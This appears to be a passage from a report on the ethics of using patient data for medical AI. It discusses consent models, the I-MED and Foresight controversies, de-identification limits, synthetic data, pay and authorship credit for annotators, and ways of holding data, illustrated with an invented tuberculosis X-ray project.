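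A veto can deprive patients of a useful tool. Ports and colleagues found no earlier dementia model built for American Indian and Alaska Native people, and there would still be none if every tribe had refused. Their study shows that large-scale research is possible with tribal approval, but refused projects rarely produce papers, so nobody knows how many good ones vetoes have stopped. Misuse of data can also harm health, as the Havasupai members' fear of their clinic showed. A community that refuses may still get the tool, because the company could train it on the other 170,000 images and the council could later allow a test on its own patients. The case for a veto is weakest where patients urgently need the research and cannot remove the leaders who refuse it.

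Large datasets mix many groups, and Nankya and colleagues ask whether developers should have to find and apply every community's rules. Applying the strictest rules to everyone would give one council control over other people's data. Keeping each group's records separate under that group's own terms is fairer, and the hospitals' codes would make this possible. The method fails when the source did not record which group each patient belonged to. Leaving a group out does not fully protect it either. *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science* warns that researchers can use one tribal nation's data as a stand-in for its neighbours. The company's contract should therefore forbid claims about the people whose council refused. Most of the other 170,000 X-rays come from patients whom no council represents, so the patients themselves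 or an ethics committee must give permission to use those.

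## Asking individual patients for permission

In the invented tuberculosis project, the company has six options for patients whom no council represents. They range from asking each patient about this one project to removing identifying details from the images, after which the law in many countries no longer requires anyone's permission. The options differ in how much patients learn and whose images end up in the training data.

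| Route | What the patient hears | Main cost | Who drops out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The purpose and sponsor of this one project, before she signs | Tracing and talking to every patient | The dead, people who have moved, people staff cannot reach | Too few images, and a skewed selection |
| Broad consent | That researchers may use her data in studies nobody has planned yet | Enrolment, and a body to vet each later study | People who never enrol, often the poorer and sicker | Later uses stray from what she imagined |
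| Dynamic consent | Each new use, through an app or website where she can change her answer | Running the system for decades | People without a phone, spare time or confidence with screens | She stops reading and accepts the default |
| Opt-out | A public notice and a way to object | Publicity, and one reliable register of objections | Objectors, who may cluster in distrustful groups | Nobody sees the notice, or the objection never reaches the database |
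| Ethics committee waiver | Usually nothing | The committee's time | Almost nobody | The committee weighs the risk to patients but not who profits |
| De-identification | Usually nothing | Software and checking | Unusual cases that staff take out | Somebody can still trace the data, or patients find out and feel deceived |

Specific consent works well for new images, because staff can ask patients while they are in the room, but it is slow for an archive. If staff needed 20 minutes to trace and talk to each of the 200,000 patients, this would take about 67,000 hours, or 40 people working for a year. If they reached half the patients and 80% of those agreed, the company would get 80,000 images, which would not be a representative sample of the archive. Patients who died of tuberculosis could not consent, so the collection would have too few images of advanced disease and the tool might be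 worse at finding it.

All of Us, a US government research programme, asks volunteers to agree to broad research use of their data, which is known as broad consent. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) describes an AI system, built on the programme's data, that writes exercise plans. The programme removes direct identifiers, shifts dates, and requires researchers to take training and sign a code of conduct. It also restricts taking individual records out of its secure computing system, so the developers chose Qwen, a Chinese language model that anyone can download, and ran it inside that system. Few volunteers can have pictured this use when they signed, but their consent covers it, and the restriction kept their records from Qwen's maker.

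Broad consent depends on good supervision of later uses. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, promised them that nobody outside would get information that identified them. The British campaign group medConfidential alleges in *The Adolescent Health Study* that copies of the data later leaked online, and that researchers could download everything from a supposedly secure workspace. The group is a fierce critic of UK Biobank, so this is one side's account. Still, a volunteer who has agreed to everything in advance can do little about a bad decision on how the data is used except withdraw.

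Dynamic consent gives people more to decide. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people who faced many detailed choices grew tired, participated little and left the default settings alone. If most patients never change the defaults, whoever sets them is deciding how those patients' data are shared.

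### Opt-outs and waivers

The European Health Data Space, a European Union law, requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for secondary uses such as research. Cervera de la Cruz, Lalova-Spinks and Shabani (2026), in *The European Health Data Space*, explain that the first proposal gave patients no way to refuse, because its drafters worried about the cost of relying on consent. After heavy criticism, lawmakers added a right to opt out in Article 71. Member states may override the opt-out for purposes closely linked to the public interest. They may also set stricter rules for some data, such as requiring people to opt in to the use of their genetic data. Lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2025 and set March 2029 as the start date for most of its rules on secondary use.

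In 2024 Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues interviewed 27 experts on the reuse of health data in 23 European countries. Many welcomed the opt-out but were nervous about telling people about it. One wanted it to be accessible but "not too much in your face either". Another thought the right to opt out was meaningless if nobody heard about it, which seems the better view. Others suggested sending every citizen a letter or adding a button to the health apps people already use. All 27 worked with reused data, so it is not surprising that several saw objectors mainly as a threat to research.

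Opt-outs can skew the training data when some groups object more than others. Suppose a hospital plans to share 200,000 X-rays, 20,000 of them from a district with good reason to distrust the state. If 40% of patients there opt out, compared with 2% elsewhere, the district's share of the training data falls from 10% to 6.4%. The overall opt-out rate would be under 6% and would not reveal this drop, so the hospital should count objections by district before it sends any data.

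Ethics committees in rich countries routinely waive the requirement for patient consent. The committee at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, did so for *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that forecasts what will happen to patients in intensive care. A committee at Heidelberg University in Germany did the same for the intensive-care records used in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026). Hospitals must still protect patients' confidentiality after a waiver. Mass General Brigham cannot share the records used for *TWICE* because they contain details that identify patients.

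US federal rules allow a waiver only if the research carries minimal risk, could not practicably be done without one, and will not harm patients' rights or welfare. Whether asking for consent is practicable depends partly on the project's budget. Employing forty staff for a year to ask for consent might be unaffordable for a university project but a small expense for a company, so a committee should ask for the figures before it accepts that consent is impractical. The rules also require researchers to inform patients afterwards where appropriate, so a committee can waive consent but require a notice in the hospital waiting room.

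De-identification can remove even the need for a waiver. Privacy laws generally protect only data about identifiable people, so the data fall outside the law once a hospital has removed enough detail. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that photographs US dermatologists take to monitor a patient can become training data without permission once they are de-identified.

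### I-MED's scans in Australia

I-MED Radiology Network is Australia's largest medical imaging company, with 250 clinics and more than 6 million procedures a year. Between April 2020 and January 2022 it supplied training data to Annalise.ai, then its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. I-MED provided fewer than 30 million patient studies and a similar number of written reports. A study is one imaging session and may include several images. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

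Journalists revealed this on 19 September 2024, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, began inquiries the next day. Australian law normally lets an organisation use personal information only for the purpose it was collected for. Without consent, an organisation can use health information for another purpose only if that purpose is directly related to the first. I-MED argued that these rules did not apply because the data were no longer personal information. It did not argue that training an AI model was directly related to the original purpose.

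The case therefore depended on the method of de-identification. I-MED first separated the data from its main records and scanned it with text recognition software. It replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with hashes, strings of characters computed from the original and hard to reverse. It shifted dates randomly within a set number of years, grouped some values into broad bands so that unusual patients would not stand out, and blacked out text on the scans, including near the edges. The contract barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients identifiable and from passing on or publishing the data. It also required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and report any personal details left in it.

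Annalise.ai reported a "very small number" of failures in which identifying details got through, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC did not publish the number. One failure in every million studies would have meant up to 30 failures.

In its July 2025 report, the OAIC accepted that I-MED could not remove the risk of re-identification entirely. The legal test is whether a person is "reasonably identifiable" in the circumstances, which depends on how costly, difficult and likely it would be to identify them. A patient who is not reasonably identifiable from a file on a company's secure server might be if the same file were on a public website, so the contract counted in I-MED's favour as well as the software. The Commissioner, Carly Kind, found the risk low enough and closed the inquiries without further action.

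This is reasonable evidence that I-MED de-identified the scans carefully, but it is not an audit. The regulator's staff checked samples that the companies supplied. The OAIC said separately that it had not opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents, and that its findings were not an endorsement of I-MED's practices.

The inquiries also did not address fairness. Once satisfied that the data were not personal information, the Commissioner did not need to ask whether patients would have agreed or who stood to gain, although I-MED was part owner of the business that received the scans. I-MED could have told new patients with little effort, since they were already filling in forms at its clinics. A line on those forms would have given them a chance to object before the company replaced their names with hashes.

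### Foresight and the Covid records

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from earlier diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a text. According to Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, researchers at University College London and King's College London built it on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, but Meta had no access to the records. They trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion medical events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The data and the model stayed inside the Secure Data Environment, a computing system controlled by NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England.

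Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most patients' lifelong records. NHS England had collected it during the pandemic for Covid purposes only. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the privacy regulator, describes the collection as the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out through their practice. England also has a national opt-out, but NHS England did not apply it to the pandemic data. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for Covid research but doubts that Foresight was Covid research.

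The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, stated in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that the model was restricted to Covid-related research and that members of the public had helped to review it. But the same announcement raised the prospect of predicting heart attacks and preventing strokes, and the researchers hoped to widen the model's scope.

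A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it about this use of the GP data. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, warned in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that a lack of patient trust would undermine any benefits of medical AI. NHS England paused the project on 29 May, and the news came out in early June.

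NHS England said in its defence that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed the agreement under which the researchers worked. The group had done so, but it had not reviewed Foresight. In *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron (2025) dated the advisory group's advice to June 2020 and July 2021, and medConfidential says Foresight began in 2023. The agreement let a consortium of universities and other bodies approve its own projects through an oversight committee with one NHS representative. NHS England's independent advisers reviewed the agreement repeatedly but none of the 71 projects on Merron's list. medConfidential reports that NHS England ended the arrangement within days of the pause and sent the pending projects to its independent advisers, who at first declined to support most of them.

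The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on Foresight. In September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The fullest account of its findings is a hostile one by medConfidential. According to that account, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project but found that it had not followed NHS England's rules. The ICO also held NHS England, not the research institute Health Data Research UK, legally responsible for how the data were used. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that the ICO agrees the de-identified records were still personal data. The ICO's own wording would be a more reliable source for these findings.

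The project was still paused when its researchers released a paper about it in August 2026. They had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had run first tests, but no results had left the secure system when their access stopped. Nobody outside the project therefore knows how well Foresight works, although NHS England's page still refers to its "significant potential benefits". According to medConfidential, the researchers have never put the project to NHS England's independent advisers.

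The government has opened the Covid-era GP data to other health research. Since February 2026, approved studies may receive the records of participants who have explicitly consented, or who lack the capacity to consent and whom the law allows the study to include (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). UK Biobank is among the first three applicants, whose consent procedures NHS England audited in 2025 and found satisfactory. Before the change, Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* reported that GPs' representatives doubted the consent condition would hold in practice. The new rule is of little use to Foresight as its researchers designed it, because nobody asked most of the 57 million people for consent.

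England's Foresight project stopped even though its records never left the health service's own system, while the Australian regulator took no action against I-MED, which sent its scans to another company. One reason is that English GPs had supplied their records on the understanding that they were for Covid work. Another is that, under the ICO's guidance, records in which codes replace names are still personal data, so the limits on their use still apply. A developer with good security may still lose access if the original promise to patients doesn't cover the new use.

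### Data that stay recognisable

According to medConfidential, NHS England removed names, addresses, birth dates and patient numbers from the records but kept every other field, including the dates of a mother's deliveries. Roughly 1,500 women give birth in England on an average day. If half of them have another child, with those births spread evenly over the next 1,500 days, on average fewer than one other woman will share both of a given mother's delivery dates. A third birth makes a match with anyone else extremely unlikely. A relative who knows the three birthdays could find the mother's record and see all her other diagnoses.

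Shifting the dates helps, but if the hospital shifts all of one patient's dates by the same amount, the gaps between the births stay the same. If it shifts each date separately, a model can no longer learn how quickly one illness follows another.

A rare diagnosis can identify a patient even when the record contains no dates, as when only one child in a province has a particular genetic disorder. A hospital can merge such cases into a broader category or leave them out, but then the model learns nothing about these diseases, and patients who have them are among those doctors misdiagnose most often.

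In images of faces and recordings of voices, the details that identify a patient are often also the medical evidence. A photograph of a facial rash can reveal who the patient is, and software can rebuild a recognisable face from a detailed head scan. Removing the face from a brain scan usually does little harm, but a dermatologist may need to see the face in a photograph. A company can distort a voice recording until nobody would recognise the speaker, but this may also remove the tremor or hoarseness that its software is supposed to detect.

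Developers who work with such data should not assume that de-identifying it removes the need to ask patients for permission. They can seek specific consent, or leave the data with the hospital and bring the model there, as the All of Us researchers did.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Consent forms often promise that a patient may withdraw at any time. If she withdraws after a model has been trained on her X-ray, the hospital can still keep the X-ray out of future models, provided it kept a key linking names to files. Removing her influence from the current model requires retraining it without her X-ray.

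Developers can reduce the work of retraining by planning for it. In the invented project, the company could divide the 200,000 images into 20 groups of 10,000, train a separate model on each, and average the 20 scores. When one patient withdraws, the company retrains only the model that used her image, which is a twentieth of the work. If 20 patients withdraw at random, their images will fall into about 13 groups, so most of the saving disappears unless the company collects the requests and retrains once a year. Each model also learns from fewer images, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model to imitate retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all trace of a patient's data.

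A model can also reveal the data it was trained on. medConfidential complains that Foresight's researchers never worked out how to show that the model did not contain personal data. A model's output can expose patients too. In the German intensive-care study, one method simply predicted that a patient's next assessment would match the last one, so publishing the predictions would have meant publishing the records. The researchers released their code but withheld the individual predictions.

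To be honest with patients, the hypothetical company should tell them the date training will start. Until then, the hospital can remove an image completely. After that, it can delete the file and exclude it from later versions of the tool, but the existing tool will not change. A form that promises withdrawal "at any time" without explaining this misleads the people who sign it.

### Synthetic patients

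Some developers hope to avoid the need for permission by using synthetic data, which software generates after learning the patterns in real records. The records of invented mothers in the Australian study of Aboriginal women are an example. Synthetic records can be useful for testing code or for sharing a dataset without sharing anyone's file. A bolder claim is that they can also make up for groups missing from the real data.

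Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, gives the example of a dataset in which people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of the records but 15% of the population. In a collection of 200,000 X-rays, that would be 1,000 real patients. To bring the group up to 15%, a developer would have to generate about 34,000 synthetic patients, or 34 for every real one. The dataset would look fair, but its information about these patients would still come only from those 1,000 people and from what the software extrapolated from other patients' data.

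Baggio argues that using generated patients can make bias worse. If doctors have treated a group badly, the generator learns the bad treatment as if it were good medicine, and because nobody can follow how the generator works, nobody can see the error grow. Researchers have long filled gaps in real records with estimates, but Baggio points out that they have studied those methods for decades and normally check whether their conclusions hold under a different method. There are no such established checks for generated patients. Baggio concedes that, because nobody can follow how the generator works, it is also impossible to be sure that bias has grown in any given case, but thinks this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

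The argument is plausible but includes no experiment. A developer could test it by training the tool with and without the synthetic records and comparing the two versions on real patients from the missing group. A team that cannot find enough real patients for this test cannot tell whether the synthetic records helped.

Synthetic data do not remove the need for permission either. Baggio argues that the people whose records train the generator should agree to this use, knowing that it will produce synthetic patients to stand in for other people. If a company trained a generator on the hospitals' X-rays without telling anyone, the same problem would remain, but patients would find it harder to notice because the published dataset would contain no real patients' X-rays.

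### What patients say they want

Rinderknecht and colleagues surveyed 199 American adults who identified as Black, Latinx, Indigenous or Asian. Of these, 64.3% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, 91% wanted to be notified of such use, and 83.4% thought they should be compensated.

These figures show that patients can want notice without objecting. At least 110 of the 199 must have been comfortable with the use and still wanted to be told about it. A hospital that doesn't tell patients because it fears refusals may therefore be offending many who would have agreed.

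The survey provides weaker evidence about differences between groups. It included 102 Black and 57 Asian respondents, but only nine who were Hispanic or Latino and four who were American Indian or Alaska Native. The researchers recruited people through an academic medical centre and a research database. About three quarters had a university degree and more than half were under 35. People with less education and worse access to care might answer differently. The survey also had no comparison group of white patients, so its results cannot show whether minority patients are more wary than others. The published answers do not show how many respondents would accept an opt-out and how many wanted to give consent first.

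Pakianathan and colleagues tested how much detail patients want in a consent form. They showed two versions on a smartphone to seven people with heart disease, aged 55 to 74, who had tracked their own health for more than a year. One version listed on a single screen who would receive the data and why. The other let patients choose, over several screens, which data went to whom. The two versions did not differ significantly on any scale. Willingness to share averaged exactly 5 out of 7 for both, and patients' sense of control was slightly higher with the single screen, at 5.62 against 4.86.

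In interviews, though, most preferred the longer version. One found it slower but easier to revise, and another said it took time and attention. Interviewees wanted detailed choices mainly for recipients they distrusted, such as insurers and government agencies, and were happy to give doctors and researchers a quick yes. Several asked that the form disclose any use of AI at the start.

Seven volunteers are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. They also already liked health gadgets and were testing a mock-up that used no real data. The interviews are still more useful than the scales for designing a form, because they show where patients want to put their effort.

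For the invented project, both studies support telling patients a lot while asking them to make few decisions. The ethics committee could waive individual consent on condition that the hospitals publicise the project for six months before any image leaves, using text messages and radio as well as posters, since many former patients will not return to the clinic. The notice would first explain that a named company wants to train AI on old X-rays, then give a free phone number for objections and the date after which nobody can remove an image from the tool. Patients who come in for new X-rays could decide during the visit whether researchers may use the image and, separately, whether a company may.

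## Paying and crediting the people who do the work

Permission to use an X-ray doesn't settle what a company owes the people whose work makes it useful. In the invented tuberculosis project, clerks pull 200,000 files, radiographers check them, doctors label them, and hospital researchers explain the gaps in the records. If the company also wants new images or recordings, patients give their time. There seems to be no survey of pay across medical AI, so most of the evidence comes from individual studies, which report more about doctors' pay than about anyone else's.

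### Health workers whose time looks free

India has more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village women who visit homes to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and contraception after two to four weeks of training. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) asked 20 of them in Rajasthan to help with a study of how AI might train them to counsel families. Each session took 45 to 60 minutes and began with a phone call from an actor, who the ASHA thought was a real client. The researchers recorded the call and told her what it was afterwards.

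The researchers did not pay the women, on the advice of the non-profit that had introduced them. The non-profit separately gave the women mobile data. An ethics board approved the plan, but Sehgal and colleagues now call the lack of payment a gap in their study, because the sessions competed with paid work. Several ASHAs complained at the end of the interview about late incentive payments and the burden of digital reporting. The researchers recommend that future training projects pay for every completed session.

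Leaving the ASHAs unpaid did not make their choice to take part any freer. Sehgal and colleagues admit that the women may have found it hard to refuse an organisation they depend on, and some seemed to think the study was a test of their performance.

Community organisations also do work that project budgets leave out. In *Come to us first* (2024), a study of such organisations' partnerships with AI developers, one member described needing separate approval from each of several countries before collecting administrative data, and another had obtained ethical approval from the government and health authorities. Members also cleaned data and wrote reports for funders, and their technology partners could easily miss the reporting work. If the X-ray project's budget covered only engineers and doctors, the hospitals would have to pay for the clerks.

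### Doctors who label data and write the answers

Doctors annotate images and write the questions, model answers and marking criteria that developers use to test medical chatbots. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for OpenAI's test, HealthBench.

The most detailed account of pay comes from Bangladesh. In *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 medical questions that patients had posted in public Facebook groups. Ten local doctors wrote the answers, earning 20 taka for each one and 5 taka for rating a colleague's. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that this came to 360 to 450 taka an hour, compared with 346 for a newly appointed government doctor. The doctors could skip questions, and they could leave at any time and still be paid for what they had finished. They knew that nobody would pass their answers on to the patients.

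Paying per item puts the risk of slow work on the worker. At 20 taka an answer, a doctor who needs more than about three and a half minutes earns less than the government rate. The rating work paid about 300 taka an hour, which was also below that rate. Writing and checking the 2,000 answers cost about 60,000 taka, roughly one month's pay for one junior doctor. *ProMedical* (2026) paid ten physicians with at least five years' experience $4 per item. That is $48 an hour if an item took five minutes and $12 if it took 20, so readers can't tell whether the pay was generous without knowing the time per item.

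Rates elsewhere vary widely. Three clinical doctoral students working on *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) each got 100 yuan ($14) for about an hour. In Japan, the physicians who adapted HealthBench for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) earned about 10,750 yen per planned hour. The American company Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, offers $125 to $140 an hour in an advert titled *Radiologist*.

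Ethics committees rarely check these rates because they treat annotators as workers, not research participants. An ethics board decided that the medical annotation in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) fell outside review, and *MedFabric* (2026) did not seek review. A committee reviewing the X-ray project would have to ask about annotators' pay on its own initiative.

Cheap labels can save a lot of money. If three doctors read each of the 200,000 X-rays, as in Hanoi, and each reading takes two minutes, the work takes 20,000 hours. That would cost about $2.5 million at Mercor's lowest rate and about $58,000 at the rate for a new government doctor in Bangladesh, taking 120 taka to the dollar. A radiologist would earn more than a new doctor, but the gap would still be very large.

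High pay can also draw radiologists away from hospital work. The same 20,000 hours would occupy about 12 radiologists for a year, a fifth of the 60 in Tanzania. If a foreign company offers several times their hospital salary, patients may wait longer for their scans. The company could limit each radiologist's hours, pay the hospital for a replacement, or start from reports that radiologists have already written, as the Thai team did.

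### What general data work suggests about medicine

Medical projects also need less specialised work, such as transcribing recordings or outlining the lungs on an X-ray, which developers can send to outsourcing firms. The evidence on those firms comes from outside medicine. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) found 17 large firms doing data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mainly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers surveyed reported short contracts, routine overwork, psychological stress and wages below national averages.

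Applying these findings to medicine involves guesswork. Much of the study concerns content moderators, who screen violent and hateful posts, while people who outline lungs don't see such material. Five of the researchers belong to a union of African moderators, and they wrote the questionnaire to serve its organising goals, so the answers may not represent the industry. But short contracts and low wages result from how clients buy the work, and a medical client could buy it the same way. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions improve when clients demand it. The X-ray company could write a minimum wage and a minimum contract length into its agreement with the outsourcing firm, and ask to speak to workers without their managers present.

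High hourly rates do not guarantee steady work either. 凤凰网's Chinese news feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who took work from Mercor after AI had taken over much of content marketing. The writer had to install monitoring software and never learned whose AI the work was for. The project stopped two days after the writer joined, and a supervisor announced days later that it was over. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* also warns that advertised rates do not show how many paid hours contractors get. Doctors with a hospital job can cope with a cancelled project more easily than people who live on such work.

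### Choosing a rate for an hour

Ethics committees worry that large payments will lead participants to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Payment can also damage the data. If a company pays only people with tuberculosis for recordings of their coughs, some healthy people will claim to have the disease, and the model will learn from false labels.

Low pay creates a different problem, because it lets a company collect data wherever people will work for the least money. People short of money can find it hard to turn down a bad rate. To guard against this, *MedFabric* paid its American annotators $50 an hour, well above the minimum wage, so that nobody would be "financially coerced" into joining.

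An ethics committee can deal with much of the worry that payment will lead people to accept too much risk by assessing the risk. If recording someone's voice is too dangerous to do for good pay, it is also too dangerous to do unpaid, and the company should make the study safer. If the risk is small, a fair wage is a good reason to take part. A laboratory test can confirm who has the disease, so people gain nothing by lying about having it. Payment remains a serious worry where a recognisable voice could expose someone to stigma, since a person who badly needs the money may give too little weight to a harm that comes years later.

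In another invented example, a company building software to turn dictated X-ray reports into text wants an hour of speech from health professionals in Bangladesh and the United States. The table uses the government doctor's 346 taka as the local wage in Bangladesh and the $50 from *MedFabric* as a stand-in for the American wage. The expenses are assumed, and the exchange rate is again 120 taka to the dollar.

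| Rule | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses only | 100 taka ($0.83) | $10 |
| Local wage | 346 taka ($2.88) | $50 |
| Equal pay at the American rate | 6,000 taka ($50) | $50 |

Participants who are paid only their expenses don't lose money by travelling, but they give their time for free. This is easier to defend for a public university whose results everyone can use than for a company that will sell the software.

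Paying local wages is common in general data work. Annotators for *GENDIS* (2026) in India, Kenya and Nigeria worked at rates set by country, and the outsourcing company Scale AI considers regional living costs when it sets pay, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). This practice values an hour of a person's time at what they could have earned locally. It also gives companies a financial incentive to collect data in poorer countries, since $50,000 buys 1,000 hours of speech in the United States or more than 17,000 in Bangladesh. One of the voice companies already pays Indian participants far less than Americans.

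Equal pay removes that reward. But 6,000 taka for an hour is more than two days' pay for a new government doctor, which is the kind of sum that alarms committees. Local universities could not match it and might struggle to recruit for their own studies. Equal pay at the Bangladeshi rate would fail because few American professionals would work for $2.88 an hour.

Many products never sell, so a share of later earnings should come on top of a wage. Shares also suit a community or hospital better than individuals. If the software earns $5 million a year and the company sets aside 1% for 10,000 speakers, each would get $5 a year, and the company would have to keep track of all of them.

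It may be best to separate what the company pays from what the participant receives. The company could budget $50 for every hour in both countries. In Bangladesh, a speaker might receive 700 taka, about twice the local wage, and the remaining $44 would go to a fund for the country's health service. The company would save nothing by moving to a poorer country, and no single payment would be large enough to alarm a committee. Speakers could fairly object that the company is giving away money they earned, so they should help decide the split. A project that records ordinary patients would need figures for patients' wages, which are probably lower than doctors' wages in both countries.

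### Data as a researcher's currency

Local researchers who collect and clean a dataset usually already have a salary, but they risk losing credit. Chabilall, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Data as scientific currency*, interviewed 16 health researchers, each from a different country in sub-Saharan Africa. One called data "a scientific currency", which researchers exchange for publications, promotion and recognition.

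Researchers can lose credit for their work by sharing data too early. Some funders require a team to make its data public a year after a study ends. A team that also teaches and treats patients, and lacks fast computers or statisticians, may publish only a paper or two in that year. A better-staffed group elsewhere can then download the data and answer the next question first, which researchers call scooping. Other interviewees described getting no credit at all. One attended a conference in Cape Town where speakers presented data from Malawi and Uganda without acknowledging researchers in those countries.

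As a result, some researchers hoard data. One interviewee belonged to a consortium whose American funder required sharing, and said only two members were willing to share. Hoarding protects researchers' careers, but it harms patients if it delays a useful tool. The interviewee who complained about the one-year limit also thought that nobody should keep data until it is out of date.

*Trust as moral currency* (Brown, Chabilall and colleagues, 2024), which argues that data sharing depends on trust, reports suggestions for change from the same interviews. One researcher proposed an embargo of two or three years, during which only the original team could use the data, and also wanted outsiders to ask the original investigator before reusing it. Another wanted users of the data to acknowledge the patients and the people who collected it. A third had won a cash award for a paper and gave half to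 the San Council, which represents San communities in South Africa, and half to the doctoral student who did the work.

The 16 interviewees came mostly through professional networks and their colleagues' recommendations, and few of the people invited took part. Their accounts explain why researchers hold back data but can't show how often they lose credit. In the X-ray project, the proposed embargo could delay a tuberculosis tool by two years. Hospital researchers could instead have the first right to publish on the images while the company trains its model, and the contract could start that period when the data are clean instead of when the grant ends.

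### What journals ask for

Most medical journals base their authorship rules on the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these tests:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically.
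3. They approved the final version.
4. They agree to answer for the accuracy of the whole work.

A radiologist who labels thousands of X-rays can pass the first test, but she fails the next two if the lead team never sends her a draft. ICMJE forbids using the rules this way and says everyone who passes the first test should have the chance to meet the others. People who only collected data or cared for patients belong in the acknowledgements, with their written permission. Acknowledgement alone is reasonable for a nurse who does not want to answer for a paper's statistics, but unfair to one who was never asked or had no paid time to read the draft. The four tests do not exclude paid workers, though none of *MedFabric*'s three paid annotators is an author.

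ICMJE added a rule on foreign-led research in 2024, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE recommendations update 2024* (2024). If a paper uses data from a lower-income country and has no local authors, editors should question this and may reject the paper. The rule leaves much to each editor's judgment, and the University of Michigan cites a study in which only 17.8% of global health journals had specific wording on local authorship.

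A lead team could satisfy an editor by adding a local researcher as an author at the last minute. To make this harder, Morton, Vercueil and colleagues propose in *Consensus statement on measures to promote equitable authorship* that teams answer a set of questions about how the partners worked together. The journal would publish the answers with the paper as a "reflexivity statement". The Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, where Morton works, says the proposal also includes advice for editors on how to weigh these statements when deciding whether to accept a paper. Because the statement is the team's own account, local partners should write part of it.

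Researchers can also earn credit for the dataset itself by publishing a data paper, an article that describes how they collected and checked the data. Other teams cite it when they use the data. The article on the Hanoi X-rays is one example, and it lists hospital radiologists among its authors. Data papers suit people who built a dataset but will not have time to analyse it before others do. Their value depends on whether universities count them when deciding promotions.

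These rules cover only published work. If a company sells a tool without publishing a paper, no journal editor can require it to credit contributors, so the hospitals need to put credit into the contract. In the X-ray project, the contract could name the hospitals, and the annotators who agree to be named, in the tool's documentation. It could also give hospital researchers the right to publish a data paper and fund the hours they need to write it. ICMJE advises teams to settle authorship while they plan the work, which for the hospitals means before they hand over the images.

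## Deciding who holds the data and whether it may leave the country

In the invented tuberculosis project, the hospitals may not have to hand over their images. The company needs a model trained on 200,000 X-rays, and it can train one without receiving a copy of them. This matters because anyone who holds a copy can keep using it after the hospitals change their minds.

### Five ways to hold the images

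| Arrangement | Who can copy the images | Who can say no later | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a copy abroad | The company and anyone it passes them to | Nobody, short of a lawsuit | Very little |
| Secure research environment | The staff who run it | The host, by closing the company's account | Servers, and staff who check what leaves |
| Federated learning | Each hospital, for its own images | Each hospital, for future training only | A capable computer and a technician at every hospital |
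| Data trust | Whoever the trustees allow | The trustees | Lawyers, salaries and slower decisions |
| Rule that data stay in the country | Anyone with access, including by remote log-in | The state, if it enforces the rule | Local storage, and the loss of some foreign partners |

At about 10 megabytes each, the 200,000 images would fit on one portable drive. That makes sending a copy the cheapest choice and the hardest to undo. The Hanoi hospitals and I-MED both released images this way and rely on the recipients to keep their promises.

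In a secure research environment, such as the one NHS England used for Foresight, approved outsiders log in, study the records and leave with only their results. The protection this gives depends on how well the host checks what they take out. An AI company will want to take out the trained model, since it cannot sell a tool that has to stay on a ministry's computers. The host should decide before training starts whether the model may leave and who will first test it for memorised records.

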